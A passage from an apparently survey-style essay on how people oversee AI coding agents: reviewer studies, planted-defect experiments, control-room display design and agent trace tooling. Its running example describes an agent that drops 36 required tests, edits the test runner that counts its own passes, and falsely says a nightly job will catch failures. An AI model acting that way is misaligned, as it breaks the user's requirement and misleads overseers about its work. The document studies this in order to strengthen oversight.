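- skimming the output and the agent's account of its changes
- trusting the agent in areas the reviewer doesn't know

These shortcuts save a lot of time, and the researchers see them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But a reviewer who relied on them would probably accept the test-suite agent's work without noticing the 36 missing tests.

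Some reviewers are much stricter. One of the 17 developers read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. This becomes time-consuming when the agent has to fix something, because a fix can change code in several places and the reviewer then has to read everything again.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reviews.

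Developers also save effort by asking the agent to check its own work. In the recordings by Qiao and colleagues, one developer asked the agent to verify something in almost 30% of prompts. That developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored zero when asked to explain it. Across the sample, the groups that most often asked for such checks spent the least time running tests themselves. The sample had only ten developers, and two of the groups had one developer each, so this pattern needs testing in a larger study.

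### Missing a planted defect

Interviews can't show how many faults people overlook, because the people interviewed don't know. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that measured this. Thirty-six people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function for each task, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent. They had to get the code through automatic checks before submitting it. They couldn't see what the checks contained, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

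Each participant experienced each of three conditions twice. In the no-defect condition, the agent's code was correct. In the silent-defect condition, the code violated a requirement or failed in an unusual case but still passed the checks. In the blatant-defect condition, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, and the silent defect was that its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero.

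Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most of them did try to check the code:

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The most common failure, in 23 tasks, was doing only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code. In five others, people produced output that showed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. A record of how often someone ran code or asked questions would have made nearly all of these reviews look diligent. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a tool could instead point out which requirements no test has covered,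 though they didn't build or test one.

### Confidence and detection

Participants who missed a defect usually didn't suspect they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect. An interface that asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore give little indication of whether they have missed something.

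Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same problem in a different task. They showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result, and half of these were wrong. Programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. That gives a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish two categories, of about 0.6, so they could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. Explanations in plain language didn't improve accuracy overall, and poor ones made people more confident.

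In *Looks Fine to Me*, the time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time needed to fix a defect after finding it, so the figures don't show that requiring ten-minute reviews would help people find more defects.

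People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people give higher ratings than others. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect.

Participants who were more skilled in Python also fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They didn't do additional checks more often in the second round, but more of their checks were relevant. Seeing their results between rounds may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of practice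 because everyone had both.

The frequency of defects in these experiments probably helped reviewers catch a larger share of them. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible one, whereas faults may be far rarer in real work, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. On the other hand, participants had no stake in the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. A different set of tasks could also easily have produced an average well above or below 39%, because participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about overlapping class times.

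### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people check the agent's next task more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that difference is real, one success is enough to make reviewers less careful again.

The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. The 11 tasks came from only six people. If each group is treated as a simple sample, 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%, and 12 in 24 with a rate from 29% to 71%, so the two ranges overlap. A test that accounted for repeated tasks by the same person gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The two groups also mostly had different tasks, with only two of the six appearing in both. The difference remained after an adjustment for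 task difficulty, but that adjustment relied on about 12 attempts per task.

The paper's totals also disagree by one. It gives a success rate of 40% for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 out of 35, but the successes in the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the group of 11, that group's rate would double. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, but it fits several participants' comments that an obvious error had made them suspicious, and it would be easy to test with more people.

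### Why eyes and heartbeats revealed little

Participants in the same experiment wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. If such devices could detect that a reviewer had stopped thinking about the work, a display could prompt the reviewer to look again.

The link between people's gaze and whether they fixed the silent defect was uncertain after the researchers adjusted for time spent and task order. On average, people's eyes came to rest on a new spot about 147 times a minute in tasks where they fixed the defect, and 167 times a minute where they missed it. But among the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other, the rate was about seven per minute higher in the successful task. The overall difference therefore seems to come from differences in how individual people's eyes move, not from how well they were checking at the time.

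The measurements from the watch didn't differ between sound and faulty code, or between defects people fixed and those they missed. Signs of arousal declined over the session, probably because participants were getting used to the laboratory. The glasses also had a pulse sensor, but its signal was too noisy to use.

Gaze and pulse are probably unreliable measures of whether someone has noticed an error. A person can look at a faulty line without comparing it with the requirement it breaks. Noticing may last only a few seconds, so an average over several minutes would hide it. A faster pulse can also come from effort, worry or the experimenter entering the room.

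A simpler measure, the share of time spent not typing, did better. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time in tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% in tasks where they missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Outside the laboratory, though, a reviewer who isn't typing may just have stepped away.

### Habituation or better code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people check agents' work less over months of working with them, which an experiment lasting an hour or two can't show. They used public code reviews from January to July 2025. An agent proposes a change to a shared project by opening a pull request, and a person can approve it, request changes or only comment. The researchers selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and compared the first half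 of each person's reviews with the second.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews that requested changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, in which reviewers with a growing workload let pull requests wait longer and then inspect them less.

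Another possible explanation is that the agents got better. The companies behind them released updates during those months, and people are right to approve code more often when it is better. The researchers made several comparisons to separate the two explanations, but most of these comparisons can't distinguish between them.

- **Size.** Agent pull requests didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more because they had less to read. A change of the same size can still contain fewer mistakes.
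- **Human code.** Approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but this is also what one would expect if only the agents had improved.
- **Experience.** Approval followed the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed more closely than it followed the date. This is the best evidence against simple improvement over time. But for any one reviewer both numbers can only go up, which makes them hard to separate, and experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks.
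- **Comments.** Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most. Better code gives a reviewer less to complain about, so this too fits both explanations.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) returned to the same reviews in September and examined 10,104 comments. If reviewers had stopped thinking, their comments might have become more repetitive or less specific. But four measures of vocabulary, technical detail and usefulness stayed flat, and average comment length stayed about the same. This weakens the case for habituation but doesn't rule it out, because a reviewer who has stopped looking leaves no comment to analyze.

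The follow-up found that each person's later comments differed in content from their earlier ones, but a reviewer's comments also change when the project moves to a new feature. A program trained to tell early comments from late ones using these differences scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the 0.71 from always guessing "late". Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in technical detail, so wording would make a poor early warning.

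Neither study measured how many defects the approved code contained, which leaves open whether reviewers were right to relax. They were right if defects per approved change fell as approval rose, and wrong if defects rose.

Evidence from elsewhere points to workload at least as much as habit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review, and received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers there had too much code of every kind to review, and were not giving AI code less scrutiny than other code.

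*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source projects for AI research reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors who ran fleets of agents.

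Many reviewers report becoming stricter. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which 125 of 200 respondents reported checking AI-written code more deeply, for example by running it themselves or testing unusual cases, because it can look clean while being wrong. These are self-reports, and people's confidence in their own reviews is a poor guide to what they catch. Still, the result makes it less likely that reviewers in general are drifting into approving everything.

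### Warning signs of fading oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills people need to do it. They propose that organizations monitor the quality of oversight as well as the agents, and they list signs to watch for. Their position paper doesn't test these signs, but some of the studies above provide relevant evidence.

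| Sign | What would be a warning | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same, or don't get longer for harder work | Short tasks went with missed defects in one experiment, but nobody has established a threshold |
| Disagreement | The person overrules the agent less and less often | Approval did rise over time, but better code could explain it |
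| Requests for evidence | The person doesn't ask for more information when stakes rise | A new proposal; in one experiment most people sought more evidence and still missed the defect |
| Planted errors | The person misses a known mistake | Measures misses directly, but the result depends heavily on the mistakes chosen |
| Style of output | The agent's text becomes more confident or easier to skim as the person tires | A new, untested proposal |
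| Later audits | A second look shows that an approval was unjustified | Untested here, and the second reviewer can also miss things |

None of these measures has been validated as an alarm for a particular reviewer. Planted errors come closest because they count misses directly. *Looks Fine to Me* in effect used this method, and its results ranged from 8% to 75%, so two reviewers of equal skill could get very different scores if one received harder defects. Review time is much easier to record and is probably most useful for comparing a person with their own past on similar work.

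Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. That would make the measures less reliable, because a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can leave the page open for ten minutes before approving.

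## Control-room displays and what carries over to agents

Most of the reviewers who missed a planted defect had tried to check the agent's code, but their checks were too general to expose it. Control-room designers have worked on a related problem for decades. A plant operator can call up hundreds of readings, and the display has to lead them to the few that show something is wrong.

### Supervising a machine that runs itself

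*Supervisory control* is the engineer Thomas Sheridan's term for work in which a person occasionally instructs a computer that handles the moment-to-moment control. Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, requires the computer to close the control loop itself, which means it measures the process, acts on it and measures again without waiting for the person. A thermostat does this with a heater, and a coding agent does it when it edits a file, runs the tests and edits again.

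Sheridan's supervisor plans the work, gives instructions, monitors, diagnoses problems, intervenes and learns from what happened. People who use agents do all of this, but the supervisor receives information continually, while a developer may come back after three hours away. A panel of current readings can't show the developer what happened in the meantime.

Mica Endsley's concept of *situation awareness* describes what a supervisor has to know. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In the test-suite run, an overseer perceives the problem when they notice that the suite now has 1,204 tests. They understand it when they realize that 36 checks no longer run on every change, even though the developer had ruled that out. They project its consequences when they see that someone could break a feature tomorrow and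 the suite would still pass. Researchers can test each level separately by pausing a simulation and asking questions.

### Drawing the rules of a process

Conventional control panels gave each sensor its own dial or number. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) proposed a different approach. In a related paper, Vicente and Rasmussen argue that operators often can't directly observe the properties that matter for their goals. For example, a water tank may have sensors for inflow, outflow and level but none for leaks, so the operator has to work out from three numbers whether water is escaping.

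The designer starts by finding the constraints that govern the process. For the tank, the main one is conservation of mass, so the level can change only by the difference between inflow and outflow.

The designer then arranges what they know about the plant in layers, from purpose to physical part. Vicente and Rasmussen call this an *abstraction hierarchy*. The top layer holds the purpose, such as supplying enough water at the right temperature. The layers below it cover, in order, the balances of mass and energy, general functions such as pumping and heating, the individual pumps and valves, and their location and appearance. Operators can move down the layers to learn how the plant achieves something, or up to learn what a part is for.

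Finally, the designer draws the constraints so that a broken one is visible. Suppose a bar above the tank shows the inflow, a bar below it shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical. When more water comes in than goes out, the line slants, and the level should rise. If the level falls instead, either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong, and the operator can see the contradiction without doing any arithmetic.

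The approach relies on Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of controlling a system: by practiced skill, by rules ("if the pressure is high, open this valve") and by reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. A good display should support all three without forcing people to reason when a simple rule would do. Reasoning takes time and effort, but operators need it for faults that nobody foresaw. The layers matter most for these faults, because an operator with no rule to follow can still check whether the balances hold.

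Researchers tested the idea with DURESS, a simulated plant in which pumps, valves and heaters supply two reservoirs with water. The operator has to meet a demand for water from each reservoir at a set temperature. One display showed the equipment and the values to be controlled, and the ecological display added the mass and energy balances. *Ecological interface design and operator competencies* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1994) introduced the longest study, in which six people ran the plant almost daily for six months. Those with the ecological display performed more consistently, detected faults sooner and diagnosed them more accurately. They learned how the plant worked if they thought about what the balances meant, but those who just reacted to the graphics could end up with shallow knowledge.

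That study had three people per display, too few to estimate the benefit reliably. Jamieson (2007), who applied the approach to petrochemical plants, describes the wider simulator evidence as favorable. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed more than two decades of applications and found that designers use the framework differently, so results from one "ecological" display don't necessarily apply to another.

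### Shapes, ranges, trends and color

The slanted line in the tank display combines two readings into one shape. Another well-known design puts eight readings on eight spokes, scales them so that all the normal values are the same distance from the center, and joins them into an octagon. When a reading changes, the octagon becomes lopsided, which people can notice faster than they can read eight numbers. The shape is less useful for diagnosis because several causes may distort it in similar ways. The tank display is more informative because its geometry follows a physical law, whereas the designer chooses the order of the spokes.

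A temperature of 340 degrees means little to someone who doesn't know the normal range, but a pointer outside a shaded band that marks the range is easy to interpret. A trend line shows when a value is drifting, which it can do for hours without leaving its band. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) recommends showing trends continuously for critical values, because people are bad at estimating trends from remembered snapshots of digital readouts.

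Color helps most when designers use little of it. If running pumps are green, stopped pumps are red and pipes are blue, operators will find it harder to notice an alarm. *Improved Operation Through Advanced Operator Interfaces* (Reising, 2004) describes a design that reserves color for critical information such as alarms. The design also shows the plant at four levels of detail at once, from an overview of the area down to groups of individual readings.

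### The ethylene plant comparison

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, tested a display with these features on professional operators. NOVA Chemicals had two nearly identical ethylene units at one site, one with conventional displays and one with the redesign. In 2004, ten operators from the conventional unit and eleven from the redesigned one dealt with the same four simulated faults, each group on its own unit's training simulator. The ASM Consortium's *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007) gives the results for each scenario:

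| Scenario | Noticed before the first alarm: conventional | Noticed before the first alarm: redesigned | Resolved: conventional | Resolved: redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 82% | 70% | 100% |
| 7 | 10% | 82% | 80% | 91% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 81% |

On average, operators with the redesigned display noticed 48% of the faults before an alarm sounded, compared with 10% for operators without it. They also finished in 10.6 minutes instead of 18.1, as Chemical Processing reports. The consortium puts their average success rate at 96%, although the four figures it gives average 93%. In scenario 8, nobody with the redesigned display noticed the fault before the alarm, so the advantage in early detection depended heavily on the type of fault.

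The comparison has other weaknesses. The operators were not randomly assigned to displays but came from different units, and the redesigned unit had started up in 2000 after extensive simulator training. The two groups had similar experience but may have differed in training or working practices. The redesign also changed the windows, navigation, trends, colors, alarms and access to documents at once, so the result can't show which changes helped. On the other hand, the conventional displays were better than the industry norm, which may have made the difference smaller.

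Honeywell, which sells control systems, leads the consortium and pays for part of its research. Member companies pay a joining fee and annual dues. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology provided $6.6 million from 1994 for earlier research that led to the design. NOVA, a member that had already built its new unit around the design, supported and took part in the comparison. All the groups involved therefore had an interest in a favorable result. The difference in early detection is large enough to take seriously, but an independent team would need to repeat the comparison to show how much of it came from the display.

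### Showing goals, reasons and expected outcomes

A supervisor has to understand the automated system as well as the process it controls. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the supervision of agents. In their model, a display shows what an agent is trying to do, why it chose that course, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. The agents in the experiments were mostly simulated robots and planning software rather than language models.

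In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided a simulated convoy while watching for hostile targets. A software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. A third of the participants saw only the suggestions, a third also saw the reason for each, such as dense fog ahead, and the rest saw the reason and how many hours old the information was.

| Information shown | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Sound suggestions rejected, of 12 | Trust score (12 to 84) |
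|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

People were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones when they were given reasons. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a d′ of 1.4 without reasons and 2.2 with them. Adding the age of the information lowered d′ to 1.7, probably because people didn't know how to interpret a fog report that was several hours old. Reported workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

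The group that made the best decisions had the lowest average trust score and rated the system as less usable than the other groups did, so a designer who chose the display with the highest ratings would have picked a worse one. Some distrust is appropriate when an agent is wrong a third of the time. In a second experiment, where people also had information about the alternative route, the agent's reasons made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

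Other experiments disagree about whether showing people more information slows them down. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target classification but slowed decisions and increased workload. In a separate study of a planning agent, people made the best decisions when they saw its plans, reasons and predictions, and they took no longer to decide. A replication with a slightly different display also found better decisions, but slower responses.

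*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favorable trend for agent transparency. Only two experiments showed increased workload, but the effects on situation awareness were mixed. Twelve of the experiments used people who weren't experts in the task.

In one of the reviewed studies, licensed nuclear operators responded faster and detected more deviations when the display showed automatic activity right next to the equipment it affected. In another experiment, where an agent ran the whole plant, operators detected fewer deviations and verified less of the system's information when they had separate screens listing the agent's past and current actions. A list of an agent's actions can apparently draw attention away from the state of whatever the agent is working on.

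Explanations can also make people too willing to agree. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of six experiments in which people chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of an imperfect adviser. A more detailed display made people faster, lowered their reported workload and increased their trust. They accepted more of the correct advice but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Yet in the two newest experiments, the detailed display contained the evidence of the adviser's mistakes, such as a missing weather symbol or a wrong score. Letting people choose when to see the details didn't improve their accuracy. They asked for them on 41% of missions.

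An overseer's most important job is rejecting wrong advice. Seeing reasons helped Wright's participants do this better, but did not help those in the combined analysis. This may be because a reason such as "dense fog ahead" was easy to compare with other messages about the route, while finding a mistake in the vehicle display took more work. If so, reasons help when the overseer can check them against independent information.

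### Which constraints can stand in for physics

Physical laws give a plant operator that independent check. For example, water can't disappear from a tank, whatever the controller does. No comparable law determines how many files a coding agent should edit or how its next step should follow from the last. Whether an edit is right depends on the instruction the agent was given.

Some constraints can partly take the place of physics, and the most useful are the stated requirements, especially those a program can check by counting. For example, "Keep every check" means that all 1,240 tests must still run. This allows a kind of mass balance, since every original test must still be in the suite, have moved somewhere else or have been deleted. If those three counts add up to less than 1,240, some tests are unaccounted for.

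Like the wall of a pipe, a list of permitted files sets a boundary, so a display can flag any change outside it, but not a harmful edit to a permitted file. A budget of time or money is easy to display, but it shows how much the agent has used, not how good the work is. Test results are better evidence of quality, as long as the agent hasn't weakened the tests.

That last condition raises a problem that plant designers rarely face. A plant's controller doesn't normally rebuild the thermometers, but the test-suite agent edited the program that runs the tests and reports how many passed. The display should therefore take its count from a separate copy of the original test runner, which the agent can't change. If the display repeats the number in the agent's final message, it adds no independent check.

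These constraints also cover only what somebody thought to write down. They would miss the new test runner's failure to rerun tests when a configuration file changes, because every test still passes and no total is wrong. To expose the defect, someone has to add the requirement that a change to any input triggers a fresh test, then change a configuration file and see whether anything reruns. Until then, the display should mark that requirement as unchecked rather than omit it or color it green.

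### A layered display for the test-suite agent

The abstraction hierarchy suggests how to arrange this information. Suppose that, of the 1,204 tests that passed at 14:40, 850 were stored results from earlier runs and 9 passed only on a second try. The display could then have four layers:

| Layer | What the overseer sees at 14:40 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Running time: 9 minutes, limit 10. Tests missing from the suite: 36, limit 0. Fresh test after any input change: unchecked. |
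| Balance | 345 passed at once + 9 passed on a retry + 850 stored results + 36 moved to a nightly job = 1,240. Nightly job: no schedule found. |
| Methods | Stored results since 10:35. One retry for database tests since 13:10. Slow tests moved at 14:40. |
| Trace entries | The exact edits, commands and results behind each line above. |

Only the 36 missing tests need a strong color. The display should show the shortfall itself, because 36 tests are less than 3% of the total and would barely shorten a bar showing all the tests. From the shortfall, the overseer can move down to the nightly job, then to the decision at 14:40, and then to the edit. The full disk at 11:50 can stay in the trace in gray, since it no longer affects the result.

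Two trend lines on the same time axis would show the running time and the number of missing tests. The running time falls from 40 minutes to 22 with no tests missing, then to 9 just as 36 tests leave the suite, so the overseer can see that the last improvement came from breaking a requirement. A third line, for tests that pass only on a retry, would show a worsening problem that the retries otherwise hide. The developer who comes back from lunch at 13:15 could also use it to judge the agent's new retry rule.

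The agent's reasons and expectations belong next to the methods, labeled as the agent's account. For the last change, the agent might state that the nightly job will catch any failure by morning, but the missing schedule shown beside that statement would contradict it. This arrangement follows the nuclear experiments, in which operators did better when automatic activity appeared next to the equipment it affected.

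Nobody has tested this layout, and it would take work to set up. Engineers can spend months on a display for a plant that will run for decades, but an agent run may be over in six hours. Coding jobs share many constraints, so a team could reuse the counts of tests, retries and changed files from one job to the next. Research jobs have fewer fixed requirements, though simple balances still apply. When an agent narrows six families of models to two, a display can show that it dropped four and when. The overseer still has to judge from the evidence whether those four deserved to be dropped.

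## How trace viewers record and draw a run

A display can show that 36 tests are missing only if a program saved the test counts, sent them to the viewer and kept them readable. Most trace viewers use records that engineers first designed for observability, the practice of finding slow or failing parts of a program. These records are more useful for tracking time, cost and errors than for checking whether an agent is still doing what its user asked.

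### Events, spans and identifiers

The simplest record is a list of timestamped events. An event shows when something happened, but not how long it took or which larger piece of work it belonged to. A *span* adds that information. It has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual arrangement for an agent: one "invoke_agent" span for the whole request, with a "chat" span below it for each call to the language model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. Suppose the test-suite agent handed the search for slow tests to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job. Some of the spans would look roughly like this:

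| Identifier | Parent | Span | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | invoke_agent: test speedup | 09:00 | 15:00 |
| B | A | execute_tool: start sub-agent | 13:40 | 14:20 |
| C | B | invoke_agent: slow-test finder | 13:40 | 14:20 |
| D | C | execute_tool: run command | 13:45 | 14:10 |
| E | A | execute_tool: edit file | 14:30 | 14:30 |
| F | A | execute_tool: run command | 14:31 | 14:40 |

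A viewer draws the hierarchy by following the parent identifiers. If the harness doesn't pass identifier B to the sub-agent, span C has no parent, and the sub-agent's 40 minutes look like a separate run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also define agent and conversation identifiers, which a viewer can use to reconnect the spans. But the conversation identifier is required only when one is available. Honeycomb, an observability company, tells its customers to put one on every span and to give each agent a unique name.

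Spans are also awkward for live monitoring, because OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span only once it has ended. The test run that starts at 14:31 may not show up until 14:40, and the span for the whole job arrives last. A command that hangs may never show up, though an overseer would especially want to know about it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, has a separate command that lists actions still running.

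### A standard that is still changing

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give spans and their contents standard names, so one viewer can read records from many kinds of agent. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by August 21. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) found in early December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so names can change. A chart that queries an old name can then show zero without an error.

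Companies are adopting the standard anyway, though unevenly. Microsoft's VS Code Copilot exports full traces. Codex and Claude Code both export log events and metrics, and Claude Code also has traces in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform in October, also as a beta.

### What gets lost on the way

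A trace first loses information in the *instrumentation*, the code that creates the spans. Engineers have to write it separately for each agent framework and update it whenever the framework changes. This takes so much time that OpenTelemetry is testing whether agents can do most of it (*Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions*, 2026). An action that nobody instrumented leaves no span, and automatic instrumentation may not cover tools that a company wrote for itself.

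A span can also make a failure look like a success. Holloran describes a program that retries a rejected request to a model. If the developer puts the span in the wrong place, the attempts look like one fast call. The full disk at 11:50 might be hidden in a similar way. The harness did execute the command, so it may record a successful tool call, and the failure would then appear only in the text that the command printed.

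By default, that text isn't in the record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise against recording instructions, messages and model outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are optional too. For the test-suite run, a viewer with the default settings would receive times, model names and token counts, but not "Keep every check" or the numbers 1,240 and 1,204, so it couldn't show that tests were missing. The session files that Claude Code and Codex save on the developer's computer do contain this text, so a viewer that reads those files directly can show it.

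Even when content recording is turned on, some content may not reach the overseer. To save money, a *sampler* may keep only some of the traces, and it often selects them when a span starts, before anyone can know whether the run will go wrong. A *collector*, a program between the agent and the viewer, then converts the records to a common format and can delete sensitive text, as in Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026). Deleting passwords is sensible, but deleting file contents also removes the evidence of what the agent changed.

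Storage systems also limit the size of each entry, and some instrumentation can shorten long messages. A shortened test log could easily lose its last lines, where test programs usually print their totals. For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. This keeps the full text, but the overseer needs access to both systems.

Finally, the viewer has to make the record readable. Many platforms show messages as raw JSON, a format meant for programs, while others reconstruct the conversation. Because the harness resends the history with every model call, one message can appear in hundreds of spans. Braintrust, another observability company, merges these copies into a single thread. The thread is much easier to read, but it doesn't show what the model received at each step or what a compaction removed.

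Even simple token totals can mislead when compared across providers. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text reread from a cache, while Anthropic's excludes it. Unless someone converts the figures, a Claude call that relies heavily on the cache appears to cost almost nothing compared with an identical OpenAI call.

### Five ways to draw a run

A *message list* shows the instruction, the agent's messages and the tool calls in order, like a chat. Laminar, an observability product, uses it as the default view for traces that can have thousands of spans, according to Laminar's *viewing traces*. A message list is the best view for seeing what happened just before a step. A reader can scroll up from 13:10 to find the failures that led to the retries. But the list hides the drop in the number of tests, because the two counts are four hours and many steps apart.

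On a *wall-clock timeline*, each span is a bar whose length shows how long the work took. An overseer can quickly see where the six hours went, including any time the agent lost after the disk filled up. Quick actions nearly vanish, however harmful they are. On a timeline 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 22 seconds, so the edit that removed 36 tests is a sliver at most. The test run that follows is a noticeably short bar, which looks like success.

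The *nested tree* indents each span under its parent, which shows who started an action. An overseer can trace a strange command to the sub-agent that ran it, and then to the step that created that sub-agent. A tree is less useful when one agent does everything, because all 500 steps may be at the same level. With several sub-agents, it can hide drift. If one sub-agent allows a retry, another loosens a time limit and a third moves the slow tests, the three changes appear in different branches and look unrelated.

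A *dependency graph* connects steps by the data they use instead of by time, which makes it the natural choice for finding out what a result is based on. With a good graph, a reader could trace the claim that the suite runs in nine minutes back to the stored results from 10:35. Missing connections are harder to notice. In the new test runner, stored results should depend on the configuration files but silently don't, and the graph would show this defect only as a missing line among hundreds of visible ones.

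An *activity feed* is a live list of short descriptions such as "editing file" or "running tests". A glance shows whether the agent is working, waiting or stuck. The feed suits someone who is already watching, but by the time the developer comes back at 13:15, the morning's work has scrolled out of view. The short labels also make the edit at 10:35 look like any other edit.

Many viewers offer several of these forms, and switching between them helps if the overseer knows what to look for. But none of the five forms compares the number of tests with the number required, as the layered display would. In all of them, the overseer has to open entries to find the two numbers.

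### Rebuilding dependencies from a log

A dependency graph is harder to produce than the other forms because most logs don't record dependencies. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a log gives the order of events, but analyzing dependencies takes a graph. Two neighboring steps may be unrelated, while another step may use a file from hours earlier.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reconstructs the graph after the run. The program first collects identifying strings, such as file names and web addresses, from the result of every tool call. When one of these strings appears in the arguments of a later call, it draws a line from the earlier result to that call. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as shared column names or search terms, and stores those links as candidates. Finally, a language model proposes corrections, and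 the program rejects any that refer to a nonexistent step or make a step depend on a later one. The graph keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's corrections distinct, so an overseer can decide how far to trust each line.

In one example, an agent calculated a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The graph showed several physical constants leading into one intermediate value, which the agent used in two other calculations. Someone checking the answer could see at once that an error in the intermediate value would affect both.

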